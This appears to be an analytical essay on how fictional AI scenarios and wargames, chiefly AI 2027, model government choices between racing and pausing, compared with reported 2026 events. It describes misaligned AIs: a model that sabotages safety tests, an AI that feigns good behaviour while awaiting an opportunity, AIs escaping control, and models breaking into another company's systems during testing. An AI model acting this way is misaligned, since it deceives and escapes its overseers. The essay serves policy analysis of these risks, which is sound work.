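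| Arms race | The government runs the project | Theft in 2027, Chinese offer in 2028 | Uncertain after the theft | US President | Refuses the offer; war or a standoff follows |
| AI Futures Project game in Washington | The AI's open misbehaviour | An AI goes rogue | No longer the main concern | Players representing governments | International shutdown, too late |
| Two Moonshots | Intelligence reports and a company's claim | Chinese crash programme | Players disagree about what it is worth | Simulated cabinet advisers | Some want to accelerate, others an understanding with China |
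| Robot Insurgency | A deadly attack, then a briefing | AI agents turn out to be responsible | No longer the main concern | Simulated cabinet advisers | Cooperation with China, plus defensive AI |
| Intelligence Rising | Teams' own research and spying | A team is about to finish | Often small | Two governments and two companies | No team delays deployment over an imminent safety concern |

### Leaked evidence of misalignment

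In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team makes its case against Agent-4 in September, and the company carries on. In October a newspaper publishes the leaked case, and subpoenas, an Oversight Committee and a vote follow. Many more people now know about the same evidence, including some who can make the White House respond. The White House was already nervous and might have stepped in eventually, but the leak brings the decision forward.

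It does not determine the result, since both of the 6–4 votes follow the same leak.

Evidence of misalignment pushes toward slowing down because it makes an AI takeover seem more likely. This push is often weak, because anyone who wants to continue can find an expert who disagrees. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that researchers have no consensus on what makes an AI safe, and that for years it has been easy to find at least one expert to vouch for almost any method.

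Some warnings don't lead to a decision. The whistleblower in the Take-off scenario goes public and faces a smear campaign. In the game where Mowshowitz played OpenAI, the company's own warning never got the President's attention. The President in Veld's rewrite does shut down Agent-4, but that firmer response is due more to a testing law and a fallback model than to better evidence.

Officials also discount evidence that comes from a rival. In June 2028, late in the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell China that its model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They do agree to have older models run American-designed tests in Chinese data centres, but the tests find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no further progress. DeepCent-2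 is in fact misaligned, but the Americans would have had a motive to say so even if it weren't.

### Theft of a model, or another rival breakthrough

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026 to speed up their research by nearly 50%. But they may get only one chance, so they also consider waiting for a better model. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. DeepCent goes from six months behind in mid-2026 to two months behind in August 2027, probably in large part because of the theft.

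In October, the committee hears that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. This argument would have been much harder to make if the theft had not happened and DeepCent were still six months behind. The theft therefore strengthens the case against a pause months before anyone proposes one. But it does not decide the vote, since the majority that votes to slow down in the slowdown ending also knows about it.

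Other governments react similarly. In the Arms race scenario, the United States responds to a theft with reprisals and refuses a mutual pause the following year. Aschenbrenner expects the discovery of Chinese spies to help bring about a national project. In Veld's rewrite, the President concentrates computing power in one company when DeepCent suddenly improves. That company then uses a fifth of its computing power for alignment and control, so fear of a rival does not always displace safety work.

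Two Moonshots complicates the pattern. The Chinese programme in the exercise has not produced anything yet, and the players Predd and colleagues observed leaned toward racing or reaching an understanding depending on what they already feared.

The officials in *AI 2027* respond to the theft by tightening security rather than pausing until their models are secure. The precautions help, because a similar theft of Agent-3 would take more than three months once OpenBrain closes many of its fast outside connections.

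### A visible disaster

Disasters make governments act, but usually against whatever visibly caused the harm. The clearest example is Decentralised Mayhem, one of two endings that Özcan and colleagues wrote for their Plateau scenario. In late 2027, the American company OmniAI publishes the weights of a capable AI agent, with safeguards meant to stop people from retraining it for malicious purposes. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December without making the model less capable. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their cybersecurity, but few listen. Professional hackers and amateurs then use uncensored versions to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

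After attackers compromise thousands of American servers, the United States, the EU and China hastily pass matching laws that ban the open publication of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest public models in the scenario had used more than ten times that amount two years earlier.

The limit is strict and reflects an unusual amount of agreement between rivals, but it closes off one way of distributing AI without requiring anyone to stop training. The disaster also creates a market for companies that keep their weights private, which release more powerful models for cyber defence and sell them to businesses under attack.

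Smaller incidents lead to narrow measures. In Veld's rewrite, four hospital deaths lead to a law on testing models. In Diplomacy, an AI agent's theft of about $140,000 contributes to a ban on releasing more capable models, but companies continue to develop them internally. The virus in Take-off leads to better disease monitoring. None of these measures stops automated AI research, which may not visibly harm anyone until late in the process.

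Governments can decide to shut everything down when an AI goes openly rogue, as in the AI Futures Project's game in Washington, but by then the AI has already escaped. A disaster can also lead a government to act against the wrong opponent. This was a danger in the Robot Insurgency exercise run by Smith and colleagues, because players' responses depended on whom they blamed. Some players also wanted defensive AI, as the businesses in Decentralised Mayhem do.

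The absence of a disaster pushes the government toward racing. By December 2027 in the race ending, earlier fears of AI-enabled biological weapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes have not come true, so people dismiss new warnings. The Oversight Committee has also grown more confident because it decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. But a misaligned AI would also behave well while it waited for a better opportunity.

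### A jump in research speed

Faster research strengthens the case for both pausing and racing. People have less time to understand each model before the next one arrives, which makes an AI takeover more likely. Each month of lead also represents more progress, so falling two months behind looks much more dangerous.

In August 2027, the White House in *AI 2027* acts on the second argument and focuses on winning. China's leaders reach similar conclusions. Even the doves in Beijing suggest trying harder to steal OpenBrain's weights, perhaps by getting into a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, whose leading chipmaker produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also tentatively raises the idea of a treaty, so acceleration makes the trailing country both more aggressive and more willing to negotiate.

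In *AI 2040*, accelerating AI progress pushes the American government toward a deal before AI can fully automate coding, which leaves officials time to negotiate. The scenario assumes a wise president, so it describes how its writers want a government to reason more than how they expect one to.

Governments often don't notice the jump. In Take-off, research at the leading companies triples in speed and no government intervenes. In Decentralised Mayhem, policymakers treat a sudden improvement in AI agents as an isolated success. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see the same delay in Intelligence Rising, where governments and the public are usually still dealing with the previous generation of AI. Faster research can force a decision only if someone with access reports it and the recipient understands what it means.

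### Public anger

In *AI 2027*, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and by the following July most Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. The administration responds with job training and unemployment insurance but keeps racing. Public anger has much more effect in October, when people can direct it at a particular model and memo. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point over the previous year, so the protests seem to be as much about what people expect as what has already happened to them.

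Public anger pushes a government to do something visible, but not necessarily to pause. In the slowdown ending, for example, the President chooses to race in February 2028. In March, when most voters want AI to stop, the Vice President campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April. All the candidates promise some mixture of beating China and staying safe, so voters have no clear way to choose one goal over the other.

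*AI 2040* presents elections much more hopefully. Its candidates debate distinct plans, and the winner carries out the one voters chose. The two stories differ more in whether anyone turns public anger into a specific policy than in how angry the public is.

Officials also have some freedom to choose what to restrict. In Decentralised Mayhem, the public is outraged at the whole AI industry, and few people distinguish between companies that publish their weights and companies that don't. But the resulting laws restrict only the publication of weights, and the companies that keep theirs private gain customers.

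### A rival's offer of a deal

Offers from the country that is behind usually fail. The United States rejects Chinese proposals in the race ending of *AI 2027*, in "Arms race", and in the "Optimal China" game. An offer from the leading country succeeds in *AI 2040* and in the game with a cautious American government.

Kwa's explanation for the two games also fits the stories. A leading country that expects to win has little reason to give up much for a pause, while a country that is behind gains from almost any guaranteed share of the future.

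Friedman doubts that this would be enough for China. He argues that its leaders see technological self-reliance as essential to the regime's security, and AI as a way to strengthen state power. So even if they feared losing the race, they might still dislike a deal that let foreigners oversee their AI industry.

The trailing side sometimes gets its way by making the race more dangerous for the leader. In one ending of Arms race, China wins concessions by blockading Taiwan and making a nuclear threat. In Veld's rewrite, the final deal follows a drone attack on a data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China. These outcomes give some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of using fear of sabotage to restrain whoever is ahead, though the same threats lead to war in other versions.

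Two evenly matched countries may still be unable to agree on a pause. In the slowdown ending, they discuss one in December 2027, but neither trusts the available checks or wants to appear weak. The United States then requires AI chips to carry tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. This technology could help verify a treaty, but the United States introduces it as part of tighter export controls.

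The treaty they sign in July 2028 gets around some of this distrust. Both countries replace their chips in stages at the same pace, so neither would gain much by backing out halfway. Inspectors don't have to find every chip. Once most chips on both sides run an AI that enforces the treaty, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat the AI in its own country.

In *AI 2040*, people do the checking. Both governments control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and says the technology to monitor what the chips are doing would take one to two years to get ready. A government that started work on it in October 2027 would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, after superintelligence had arrived in both endings of *AI 2027*.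 Inspectors could confirm much sooner that a data centre was switched off, so a government in a hurry might find a complete pause easier to verify than a careful slowdown.

### What opens a decision and what settles it

Leaks, disasters and public anger mainly push officials to make a decision, because they make it hard to go on as before without explaining why. A jump in research speed can do the same if officials notice it. Whether they race or pause then depends on conditions that were mostly in place beforehand: the size of the lead, beliefs about what a lead is worth, trust in verification, and who has a vote. A theft can force an immediate response, and it also changes one of these conditions by shrinking the lead for every later decision.

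A side's lead limits how long it can safely pause alone. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback plan for a world without a global pause. AI companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for the length of their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They would wait until the last moment to pause, so that they could use AIs on the brink of superintelligence for alignment research. One careful company might have six months for this, while two together might have only two months. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race cannot be stopped.

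The plan needs companies that will stop near the end of the race, but no team in Intelligence Rising has ever stopped because of an imminent safety concern. The AI Futures Project likewise expects that the winner of the race will have only a small lead and won't slow down alone to reduce the risk. A lead makes caution possible, but in the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't become more cautious as its lead grows.

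Beliefs about first-mover advantage help explain why a crisis leads to cooperation in one story and an arms race in another. In the Plateau scenario, policymakers and defence analysts have concluded by 2027 that AI will not provide a decisive military edge. About a year later, the United States, the EU and China pass matching bans on publishing model weights. In *AI 2027*, officials think that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and the treaty talks fail. The comparison is imperfect, because a ban on publishing weights requires a government to give up much less than a pause does.

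A deal is a real option only if the government trusts the means of verifying it. Otherwise, agreeing to one amounts to losing the race. In *AI 2027* and Arms race, China offers deals before America has a trusted way to check compliance. The President in *AI 2040* accepts inspections.

The decision-makers also have different interests. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's executives sit on the committee that judges their own product, and the chief executive proposes the compromise that would let the company continue. In Veld's rewrite, the President gets a report from government experts and decides without the company's vote. It is unclear whether a committee without executives would have slowed down in *AI 2027*, because the votes are anonymous and the officials also feared China.

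Astral Codex Ten argues for having a plan ready early, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan at that point shapes what happens next. In the scenario's October 2027, the chief executive has a plan that sounds moderate and needs no new institutions. Those who want to stop Agent-4 also have a plan, but no agreement with China to accompany it.

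### Taking control can lead to either choice

A government can seize or merge AI companies without deciding to slow down. In *AI 2027*, the White House creates the Oversight Committee before the vote, so it has the same formal control over OpenBrain in both endings. It merges the leading companies only in the ending where it slows down. In that ending, the President loses ground to China by restricting Agent-4, then uses the Defense Production Act to merge the companies and regain it.

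Officials first plan that merger in August to protect their lead, then carry it out in November to recover from a pause. The transfer of data centres to OpenBrain would look the same for either purpose. In Veld's rewrite, a similar transfer puts a different company in charge and moves more computing power into safety.

Nationalisation serves both racing and pausing in Intelligence Rising too. Aschenbrenner hopes that a national project would use part of its lead to work on safety, while the one in the *AI 2040* team's story about Plan B ends in sabotage and the threat of war. Nationalising AI lets a government carry out its choice, and may also give its leaders a new reason to keep going, because the AI would now belong to them.

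### A simple model of the choice

The following model is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the scenarios. Suppose officials compare only two dangers. Pausing is the better choice if

**p × T > q × C**

Here p is the amount by which a pause reduces the probability of an AI takeover, and T is how bad a takeover would be. Similarly, q is the amount by which a pause increases the probability of losing the lead, and C is how bad that would be. T and C can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. If T is 100 and C is 16, officials regard a takeover as about six times as bad as losing the lead.

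| Situation | p × T | q × C | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | Pause |
| After a theft raises q | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 | Race |
| After a leak also raises p | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 | Pause |
| After a verified deal lowers q | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 | Pause, by a wide margin |

The 0.1 in the last row is loosely based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project under its deal would have less than a 10% chance of winning. It leaves out the possibility that the deal collapses.

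In the model, two committee members can read the same memo and vote differently. Both might accept the figures after the theft and the leak, so that p is 0.2 and q is 0.8. A member who sets C at 16 expects a loss of 20 from racing and 12.8 from pausing, and votes to pause. A colleague who thinks losing to China would be worse sets C at 30, expects losses of 20 and 24, and votes to race. At these probabilities, members vote to race if C is above 25. A member who considers Chinese dominance as bad as a takeover would vote to pause only if p were larger than q.

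The number q measures how much a pause adds to the chance of losing the lead. A single theft of a model raises q, because the rival can now catch up while the first country waits. But if the rival can steal every new model, the first country will struggle to keep its lead even by racing. It then has less to lose by pausing, so q may fall.

Lifland's rough estimates for the plans in *AI 2040* imply that, compared with a race, p is 0.15 if the leading company uses some of its lead for safety and 0.47 under a verified deal. A deal can therefore make a pause less risky and let it last long enough to do more good.

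In the model, a pause is a single choice of fixed length, but real officials could pause for two weeks and then reassess. A short pause might remove little risk directly but produce better evidence, as locking Agent-4's shared memory does in the slowdown ending. The model also treats losing the lead and suffering a takeover as separate dangers, but America would face both if it paused and China then built a misaligned superintelligence. That possibility makes p smaller for a country that pauses alone.

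The model leaves out some drawbacks of winning the race. The AI Futures Project expects that even if the companies align their AIs, a tiny group, or perhaps one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. A president who expected to be in that group might not see this as a drawback. The model also leaves out the danger of war and each official's personal interests.

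Delay is also risky because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, the longer humanity waits for advanced AI, the longer it faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. This argument applies more to a very long pause than to a slowdown of a few years. In the plan described in *AI 2040*, the economy would still roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo.

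Finally, the officials need honest estimates of p and q, but these may come from the AI they are thinking of stopping. In *AI 2027*, the committee's evidence comes from that AI after the vote to race. If the estimates are dishonest, the members could do the arithmetic correctly and still get the answer that serves the AI's goals.

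## How much the fictional decisions say about real ones

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, six of the ten committee members vote to keep using Agent-4 because the writers found that outcome plausible. Another team could have written a 7–3 vote to stop without contradicting any known fact. Counting the scenarios in which governments race would therefore mostly measure how many writers expect them to.

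The reasons given for a fictional decision are better evidence about real decisions than the outcome is. A reader can ask whether a company has an interest in reassuring the President, or whether a country with a two-month lead can safely spend three months rebuilding its best model. Someone could agree with the scenario on both points and still find the vote unlikely. The purpose of each ending also matters, since only the race ending was meant to show what a government would probably do.

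A detailed story also tends to feel more likely than it is. Each new detail makes the events easier to picture but is also one more thing that might not happen. If a story needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. People can react strongly even to a story labeled as imaginary. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis in 2028. Citrini called it a thought exercise, but people viewed it millions of times, and it reportedly pushed down the share prices of major technology and financial companies.

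Lifland defends specific claims on the grounds that they can be useful without being probable. This defence works best for a reader who compares several stories. The Centre for Future Generations makes that easier by offering ten endings. *AI 2027* has only two, and the story is the same in both until October 2027. A reader who weighs the two endings carefully may still take the shared part for granted, including the theft of Agent-2 and the White House's slowness to understand what it has been told.

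### What research on wargames suggests

In a game, nobody writes the President's answer beforehand. But games have their own weaknesses, which researchers have studied for longer than they have studied AI scenarios. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way trade-off between realism, engaging play and usefulness for analysis. A realistic game has so many details that researchers struggle to tell which one caused a decision. A very simple game makes causes easier to isolate, but bored players may choose carelessly.

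Players also face no real consequences for their decisions, and Reddie and colleagues point out that the consequences within a game matter only as much as the players care about the result. The games may therefore contain too many pauses, since a player can't lose an election for ordering one, and too many wars, since nobody dies in a simulated missile strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted games are more prone to escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict. Most of the AI exercises put people around a table, which should help, but some compress several months of war into half an hour.

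Players also bring their own assumptions about the world. Reddie and colleagues worked on SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation with invented countries. People played the large country at the top of the map as Russia and treated the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. Players surely also bring their ideas about China into a game that names it. When a team playing China cheats on a treaty, its decision is therefore partly evidence of what the players, mostly Europeans and Americans in Intelligence Rising, believe about China.

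The best evidence that the fictional decisions tell us something about real ones is the role-play research that Avin and colleagues cite, which suggests that interaction adds something a lone forecaster misses. But that research was about conflicts between people and organisations, and it is unclear how well the result applies to a crisis in which one party is an AI smarter than the person playing it.

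Many players are also volunteers who were worried about AI before the game. Real officials may share that worry more than one would expect. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. People who answer such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject, so the results do not show what the typical official thinks.

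A belief of that kind also doesn't determine what an official would do. If an official puts the chance of a takeover at exactly 10%, a pause could at most remove all of that risk, which makes p equal to 0.1 in the simple model of the choice. With the model's other figures unchanged, this official would pause at the start but race after a theft.

Facilitators also steer the games, but they have more power over what happens to the players than over what the players choose. In the Paris session of Intelligence Rising, the teams ignored Gruetzemacher's warning and kept racing. He then decided what their model did after it escaped. The teams' decision to race is at least weak evidence of how people act under competitive pressure, but the extinction that followed reflects only the game's assumptions. Similarly, in the other series, a facilitator's ruling that an AI has persuaded a minister is not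 evidence that it could persuade a real one.

### Controlled comparisons and small numbers

RAND's exercises follow a script, so a group's first recommendation cannot change the second turn. Reddie and colleagues describe a similar design in the International Crisis Wargame, whose players form a national security cabinet and face a scripted adversary. Its designers accept the loss of interaction because they vary selected details of the crisis between groups and compare what the groups do about nuclear weapons. RAND has changed Robot Insurgency between runs only to sharpen the discussion, so it does not yet have a controlled comparison to make up for the lost interaction.

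*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game in which expert players advised the President during a fictional crisis between the United States and China that involved a new AI-enabled weapon. Researchers randomly gave each team one of four descriptions of the weapon, which combined high or low accuracy with a well or poorly trained crew. If teams told the weapon was accurate consistently gave bolder advice, accuracy would be the likely reason. Organisers of AI exercises could likewise randomly vary the size of the American lead between teams and compare their decisions.

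Researchers would need many more games to tell whether a longer lead makes a pause more likely. If a longer lead raised the share of games that end in a pause from 30% to 50%, they would need about 90 games with the long lead and 90 with the short one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. None of the three series has published results from nearly that many comparable games.

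A small sample matters less when a finding has no exceptions. No team in Intelligence Rising's 43 games delayed deployment over an imminent safety concern. If the games were independent and facilitators offered the choice in every one, the true rate of such delays among similar players could plausibly be as high as 7%, which is still low. The finding is fairly strong evidence of how these people play this game.

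A single game can also be enough when the purpose is to find new options, because a useful option needs to turn up only once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish such games from those used to explore how people decide under different conditions. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, and officials can judge that proposal on its merits without knowing how often players ask for one. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) treats military wargames as neither predictions nor complete copies of reality, and recommends combining them with analysis, history and real-world experience.

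### How independent the cases are

The cases are less independent than they look, because the same few people wrote, reviewed or inspired many of them. Their results could still be right, but people with the same friends, funders and reading lists can make the same mistakes.

The overlap matters most for assumptions that nearly all the scenarios start from, such as the possibility of superintelligence within a few years. Ten scenarios that assume this support it no more than one does. Forecasters have to defend it with measurements of the technology, which have so far held up better than many critics expected.

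Intelligence Rising offers somewhat more independent evidence about governments. The last of its 43 games took place in July 2024, nine months before *AI 2027* appeared, so its players could not have copied the slow governments in that story. The designers wrote rules that punish slow governments, but the players chose to have their governments act slowly.

The cases' disagreements are also informative because the cases share assumptions about AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a long lead would let a government slow down, while the fictional President in the race ending becomes less willing to stop as his lead grows. The shared assumptions evidently do not settle how leaders behave when they are winning. A longer story or a better capability forecast would not settle it either.

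### Whether race stories encourage racing

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. He mentioned it to the columnist Douthat (2025) in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a podcast interview released on 21 May, about seven weeks after the scenario. He was unsure about a pause because he feared that China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

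One critic of the story's politics regards this answer as proof that the story failed. The critic argues that readers take it as a warning about competition with China, because the spies and the arms race are more gripping than the argument about safety. The story also removes every serious American rival to OpenBrain, and only an American AI turns out to be aligned, so being safe, beating China and helping OpenBrain become the same goal.

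This complaint is reasonable for the slowdown ending, in which the President merges the other companies' projects into OpenBrain and a well-behaved American AI makes a deal with a treacherous Chinese one. It is less fair to the race ending, in which the United States keeps its lead and the winning AI helps to kill almost everyone. AI 2027 also states that it does not recommend what it depicts, though this may have little effect on readers who remember the plot and forget the introduction.

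Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the interview. Vance did not dismiss the idea of a pause, which this reader thought was a remarkable result for a single piece of writing. American policymakers had also seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so they probably did not get that view from a story.

A House hearing in June 2025 supports that last point. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control (Congress, 2025). He used this story about uncontrolled AI to warn that China is making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence and that America cannot let this happen.

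It is hard to say how much *AI 2027* has affected policy. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put its readership in the millions. Congressional staffers have played the team's games, and Kokotajlo has testified before a Senate subcommittee, but none of this ties the story to a particular government decision. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His praise could reflect his fear of falling behind China or an ordinary dislike of regulation.

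Researchers could partly test whether race stories cause racing by giving some officials the race ending, some the slowdown ending and some *AI 2040*, then asking all of them whether they would accept a Chinese offer to pause. For now, the claim rests on a few quotations from people who already saw China as the main problem.

### Warnings from AI company staff in 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, and had already reported it to law enforcement (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

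The authorities heard about the break-in from the victim before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The White House in *AI 2027* has no such source, because Agent-4 does nothing that an outsider could report. Outsiders can alert the government only when an AI causes trouble outside the company and gets caught.

Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenBrain's leaders decline to take a comparable step with Agent-4 in September 2027, but doing so would mean giving up their best researcher. OpenAI, by contrast, described its model as a research prototype that it had never meant to release.

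On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signers and said they wanted the option of slowing down later.

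When China offers a deal, several of the fictional governments lack the tools that the signers asked for. At the fictional OpenBrain, a small safety team pleads with executives who want to continue, and a whistleblower has to take its memo to a newspaper. In 2026, by contrast, some of the real executives signed the warning themselves while their companies went on competing. In both the stories and the signers' account, companies continue because one that stops alone may lose to a less careful rival.

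A closer match to the leaked memo came on 24 November. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Faisal (2026) summarises the three options under debate in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*: keep future models internal, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models.

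A company can keep a model internal, apparently out of caution, and still use it to speed up research out of public view, as the fictional OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in its response to the report, saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The fictional leak leads to subpoenas and an Oversight Committee within the month. But it concerns a single model and gives specific test results that legislators can ask about. The real report described unnamed employees' fears about several models, which is a weaker basis for a subpoena.

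### What officials heard and did

The clearest real example of companies briefing officials before the public concerns encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

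In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain likewise takes Agent-2 to the executive branch before the public knows about it, and officials there care most about cyberwarfare. Real officials also responded to a security problem, urging a faster move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. The briefing they are known to have received was about what an AI had discovered, and officials can act sensibly on such a discovery without asking how quickly AI is improving.

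Even with good information, the government sent a confusing message. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency issued a notice on 2 December calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the agency joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the administration and the companies coordinated their statements. Fictional governments usually communicate consistently once they have decided something, which probably overestimates how well real governments do this.

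The real US government has been more willing to restrict AI products than the fictional White House in *AI 2027*, where Agent-3-mini goes on sale although officials believe its weights could help terrorists destroy civilisation. In the summer of 2026, as Nolan recounts, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Such restrictions affect customers, but a company could keep using a restricted model for its own research unless the order also covered internal use.

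The public can't easily see the rules behind these interventions. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. That month President Trump called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" and described attempts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). On 29 September he signed an accord with AI companies that includes safety commitments. A prediction of his choice at a decision point could be badly wrong if it relied on only one of those acts.

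The accord is voluntary, whereas OpenBrain's Oversight Committee gives government employees seats and votes. A company that signs the accord still decides for itself whether to stop, and its signature would not assure Beijing that it had slowed down.

Congress has looked for information outside the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). In *AI 2027*, Congress plays no part in any decision until the memo leaks. Sanders's hour-long briefing gives senators a reason to ask for access to internal models before a scandal, though it does not provide that access.

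### The six questions in 2026

The questions used to compare the fictional governments can also be put to the public record of 2026:

| Question | *AI 2027*, up to the vote | Public record, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who learns about automated research? | A few dozen officials, and the public much later | Anyone who reads the reports by METR and OpenAI, though companies withhold some of the best evidence |
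| Through which channel? | Company briefings, then a newspaper | Company reports, outside evaluators and the press |
| What evidence? | A research multiplier of 25, then a memo about one model | A speed-up of about two times at Anthropic, an escape from a test environment, and employees' fears |
| Which options? | Seizing data centres, strikes, a treaty, more monitoring | Product restrictions and voluntary commitments, with a pacing effort proposed by company staff |
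| How large a lead? | Two months over China | About six months, by Kokotajlo's estimate |
| Who decides? | The President, then a committee of ten | Each company for itself, with the White House stepping in on some releases |

The number of leading companies may be the most important difference. OpenBrain's government is briefed on and has to control only one project, while the real government deals with at least two companies whose unreleased models made similar discoveries at about the same time. This gives officials a second source of information, which the President in Veld's rewrite uses well. It also means that ordering one company to stop would not stop the research and could benefit a competitor.

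Because there are several companies and their commitments are voluntary, there may never be a vote like the committee's. Officials could instead delay a release, accept a company's promise and leave a lab's internal research alone, and together those choices would amount to racing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe many hard-to-reverse decisions, which fits 2026 better than a single decision point does. That could change quickly because, according to the AI Futures Project's measurements, the technology has not yet reached the stage at which the fictional White House takes the explosion seriously.

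The public record may also be misleading. Reddie and colleagues warn that collections of known cyberattacks probably leave out many sophisticated ones because states keep those secret. Public records of government briefings probably have the same gap. In *AI 2027*, only a few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do in early 2027, and a newspaper reader would not know that the White House had heard about automated research. A real briefing on the subject could already have taken place without leaving a public trace. Anthropic dates the cryptographic discoveries only to "recent months", and the two companies have declined to publish exactly when they made them.
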